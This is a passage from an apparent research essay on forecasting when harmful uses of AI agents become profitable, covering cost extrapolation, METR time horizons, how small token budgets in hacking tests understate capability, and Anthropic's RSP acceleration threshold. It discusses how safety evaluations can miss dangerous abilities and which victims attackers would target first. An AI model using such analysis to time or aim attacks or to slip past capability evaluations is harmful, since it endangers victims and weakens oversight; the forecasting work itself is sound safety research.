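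Assuming that a rapid decline in cost must soon end can be a worse mistake than extrapolating it. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. By 2020, solar therefore cost about a quarter of what the average projection implied. Many energy models also set a minimum for the cost, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

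Supply shortages can still interrupt a trend. Quartz reports that solar prices rose slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon became expensive, and a shortage of AI chips could have a similar effect. Short price histories are another problem, and AI agents have an even shorter one than hydrogen electrolysers. When Way and colleagues tested their method, it did worse on electrolysers, which had a short and volatile price history, than on solar, wind and batteries.

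### Price and adoption

Knowing when something will become affordable is not enough to predict how many people will use it. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They also warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Solar is still far below that share, even though its costs have continued to fall. Quartz attributes the slow adoption of renewable energy partly to politics and to resistance from established energy companies.

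Forecasters often assume that adoption follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting one. Fitting is difficult in the early years because a technology that will reach 5% of its market and one that will reach 95% can have nearly identical adoption records.

For a harmful use of agents, the lead time therefore gives the date when the use could become profitable. How many attacks follow also depends on skill, access to models, detection and the work of collecting the money. Governments would need incident reports to tell whether the use was spreading.

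### Forecasts of AI ability so far

An agent's cost per success depends on how often it succeeds, so forecasting cost also requires forecasting ability. In February 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have started with the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and assumed that horizons would double every seven months, as METR had found for 2019 to 2025. The table compares the resulting dates with the dates METR's measurements suggested by November, when the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

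| 50% horizon | Date forecast in February 2026 | Date as it looked in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | November 2027 | Already reached |
| 160 hours (a working month) | January 2029 | Mid-2027 |

A planner who relied on the February forecast would have lost a year of preparation for week-long tasks and about a year and a half for month-long ones. This error came from assuming that the long-run trend would continue when progress had already sped up, and it did not require a fall in token prices.

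Experts who allowed for faster progress were also wrong. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she added some time in case progress was speeding up. By March 5, after Claude Opus 4.6 had come out, she expected more than 100 hours. The horizon reported in November, about a working week, lies between her two forecasts, which suggests that a quick correction can overshoot, although the November figure comes from a newer set of tasks.

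Even the starting point is uncertain. METR's January 2026 revision narrowed the range for Opus 4.5, but the upper limit was still 2.3 times the central estimate. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that gap equals about four months of progress. METR also found that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes AI abilities as "getting harder to measure".

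Cotra doubts that the horizon will mean much for tasks that take a person several weeks, because long projects are easier to divide than short ones. A cost forecast based on the horizon could therefore be too pessimistic about what an agent can do. At the prices used earlier, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would spend about $17,500 per success on a 160-hour plan if it had to restart after every failure, but about $5,600 if it could complete and check the plan in four equal parts. If costs fall 13-fold a year, they would take about five months to fall by the same factor of three.

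Naam makes the opposite criticism, that real work lags far behind the benchmarks. At 80% success, he found a 33-fold gap between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's own, and he finds that it is widening. Agents would need about 18 months to close a gap of that size if their horizons doubled every 3.6 months. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length.

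The harmful task probably determines whether the benchmark trend or Naam's slower one is the better guide. Newsroom America reports that developers can train models more easily on tasks where software can check the answers. The benchmark trend may therefore fit an intrusion, which has a clear outcome, while Naam's may fit a plan that depends on judging people or choosing a research direction.

### How a small test budget hides an ability

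An agent that fails a test may have run out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models use many more tokens than testers usually allow. The agents could summarise their history when it grew too long and submit many answers. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, they were told whether each answer was right.

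| Benchmark | Usual maximum, in tokens | Maximum in the study | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
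| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on that test and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. Scores on software tests improved little, partly because their usual budgets were already large.

Hacking tests are more worrying. On a set of 71 short challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On the simulated network with 32 milestones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Claude Fable 5.2 cost about 50 cents per million tokens on *OWE-Bench*, so 50 million tokens would cost $25 at that price. A test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens would show only what an attacker could do for $1.25. METR's review mentions that the institute has used a cap of that size for cyber tests because agents otherwise succeeded too often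 to calculate a horizon. The cap is a reasonable way to compare models, but the result understates what a determined attacker could do.

Newer models generally scored higher with large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the gain came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less from using fewer tokens. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore understate each generation's capabilities by more than the last. It could also produce a misleading cost curve, in which no model succeeds for several generations and then cheap successes suddenly appear.

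Feedback also affected the success rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised it by 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. Attackers usually learn whether they have gained access, so a realistic hacking test should provide that information. It should also count failed attempts that would have alerted a defender.

### Cost in safety frameworks

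AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe dangerous abilities and the precautions the developer will take when a model acquires them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one threshold in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets this threshold when its AI capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause.

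This threshold depends on the speed of progress, regardless of cost. A company that doubled its pace by spending billions on agents would cross it, as would one that did so cheaply. That makes sense for risks inside a company that can afford the agents, but it doesn't help predict when smaller organisations could do the same. The policy also distinguishes automation from growth in computing power, though the two may be hard to separate in practice because running more research agents takes more computing power.

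METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" it. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

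If costs began to fall faster in the same proportion, a 13-fold annual fall would become 169-fold, and a 100-fold gap would close in 11 months instead of 22. Across METR's interval, it would close in 7 to 17 months. Prices may not respond that way, and recent price records may already include some of the acceleration, but a planner who extrapolates from 2024 and 2025 should at least calculate the shorter lead time.

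A capability threshold also needs a stated budget, since an agent may fail at $1 per attempt and succeed at $25. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models across the same wide range of budgets when the results inform safety thresholds. They note that tests with large budgets show what well-funded groups could do, while tests with small budgets show what people with few resources could do.

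### What a useful indicator would record

An indicator for one dangerous task would start with the task's cost per success at several budgets. The table gives invented results for a task that would be profitable at a cost of $50 per success.

| Average spending per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Cost per success | Lead time at 13-fold a year | Lead time at 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
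| $1 | 0 | Unknown | No date | No date |
| $10 | 2 | $500 | 11 months | 25 months |
| $100 | 30 | $333 | 9 months | 21 months |

Testers who tried only the $1 budget couldn't safely conclude that the danger was remote, because they couldn't rule out that the task was already worth its cost. An agent that succeeded in 2% of $1 attempts would cost $50 per success on average, but would have a 13% chance of failing all 100 attempts.

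Two successes are also too few to forecast a precise date. The 95% interval for the $10 budget runs from about $140 to $4,100 per success, and at the faster rate the lead time differs by 16 months between those two ends. Testing all three budgets would cost $11,100 in inference. A government institute could afford to repeat the tests for each important new model and run more attempts at the budgets where successes were rare.

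The indicator should give the cost both with and without review. If an operator needs v dollars' worth of human review per success and that cost stays constant, inference has to fall to V − v, so

lead time = ln(C/(V − v)) / ln(f).

If the operator in the example spends $40 on review for each success, inference cost per success has to fall from $333 to $10, which takes 16 months at 13-fold a year. An operator who skips review can start after nine months. If review costs $50 or more, the careful operator never breaks even, however cheap inference becomes. The cost without review therefore gives the earlier warning, and it is the right measure for forecasting when criminals and careless companies will deploy agents.

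Prices for open-weight models need a separate record, because developers can't cut off access to them. If testers record when closed and open-weight models each first reach the break-even price, they can estimate how long developers' control over access is likely to matter.

The value to the operator is the hardest part to measure. Police records and insurance claims could give typical takings, and the price criminals already pay people for the same work would also help. METR points out in its review that a ratio of the two costs, unlike the expenditure horizon, still works when the agent is better than people at every budget. Forecasters need the spread of takings as well as the average. If a few victims would yield $50,000 each and many thousands would yield $50 each, the agent becomes worth using against the first group long before the second, and defenders should protect them in that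 order.

Each record should also include the date, the token prices, the agent software and the feedback the agent received. Without those details, nobody could tell a real fall in cost from a change in the test.

### When the indicator would fail

Sudden gains in ability are the most serious problem. Extrapolation works best when an agent already succeeds sometimes and each success gradually becomes cheaper. But according to McFadyen and colleagues, new models have gained largely by solving tasks that earlier ones could not. The indicator for such a task might show no successes one month and an affordable price the next. Testing unreleased models at large budgets would help, because it could reveal the ability before the public had access to it.

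Subsidised prices cause a smaller error. Operators respond to the price they pay, so a subsidised price is the right one to use in a forecast while the subsidy lasts. When the subsidy ends, the break-even date is delayed, by 15 months if the price quadruples and costs fall 3-fold a year. Prices for open-weight models are a useful check because they are less likely to be subsidised. Criminals who run agents on stolen accounts pay nothing for inference, so price lists don't apply to them.

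The indicator is least useful for operators who hardly care about cost, such as governments and developers that run their own agents. For these operators, planners would have to watch the success rate at the largest budget testers can afford, and the first recorded success may come with no lead time.
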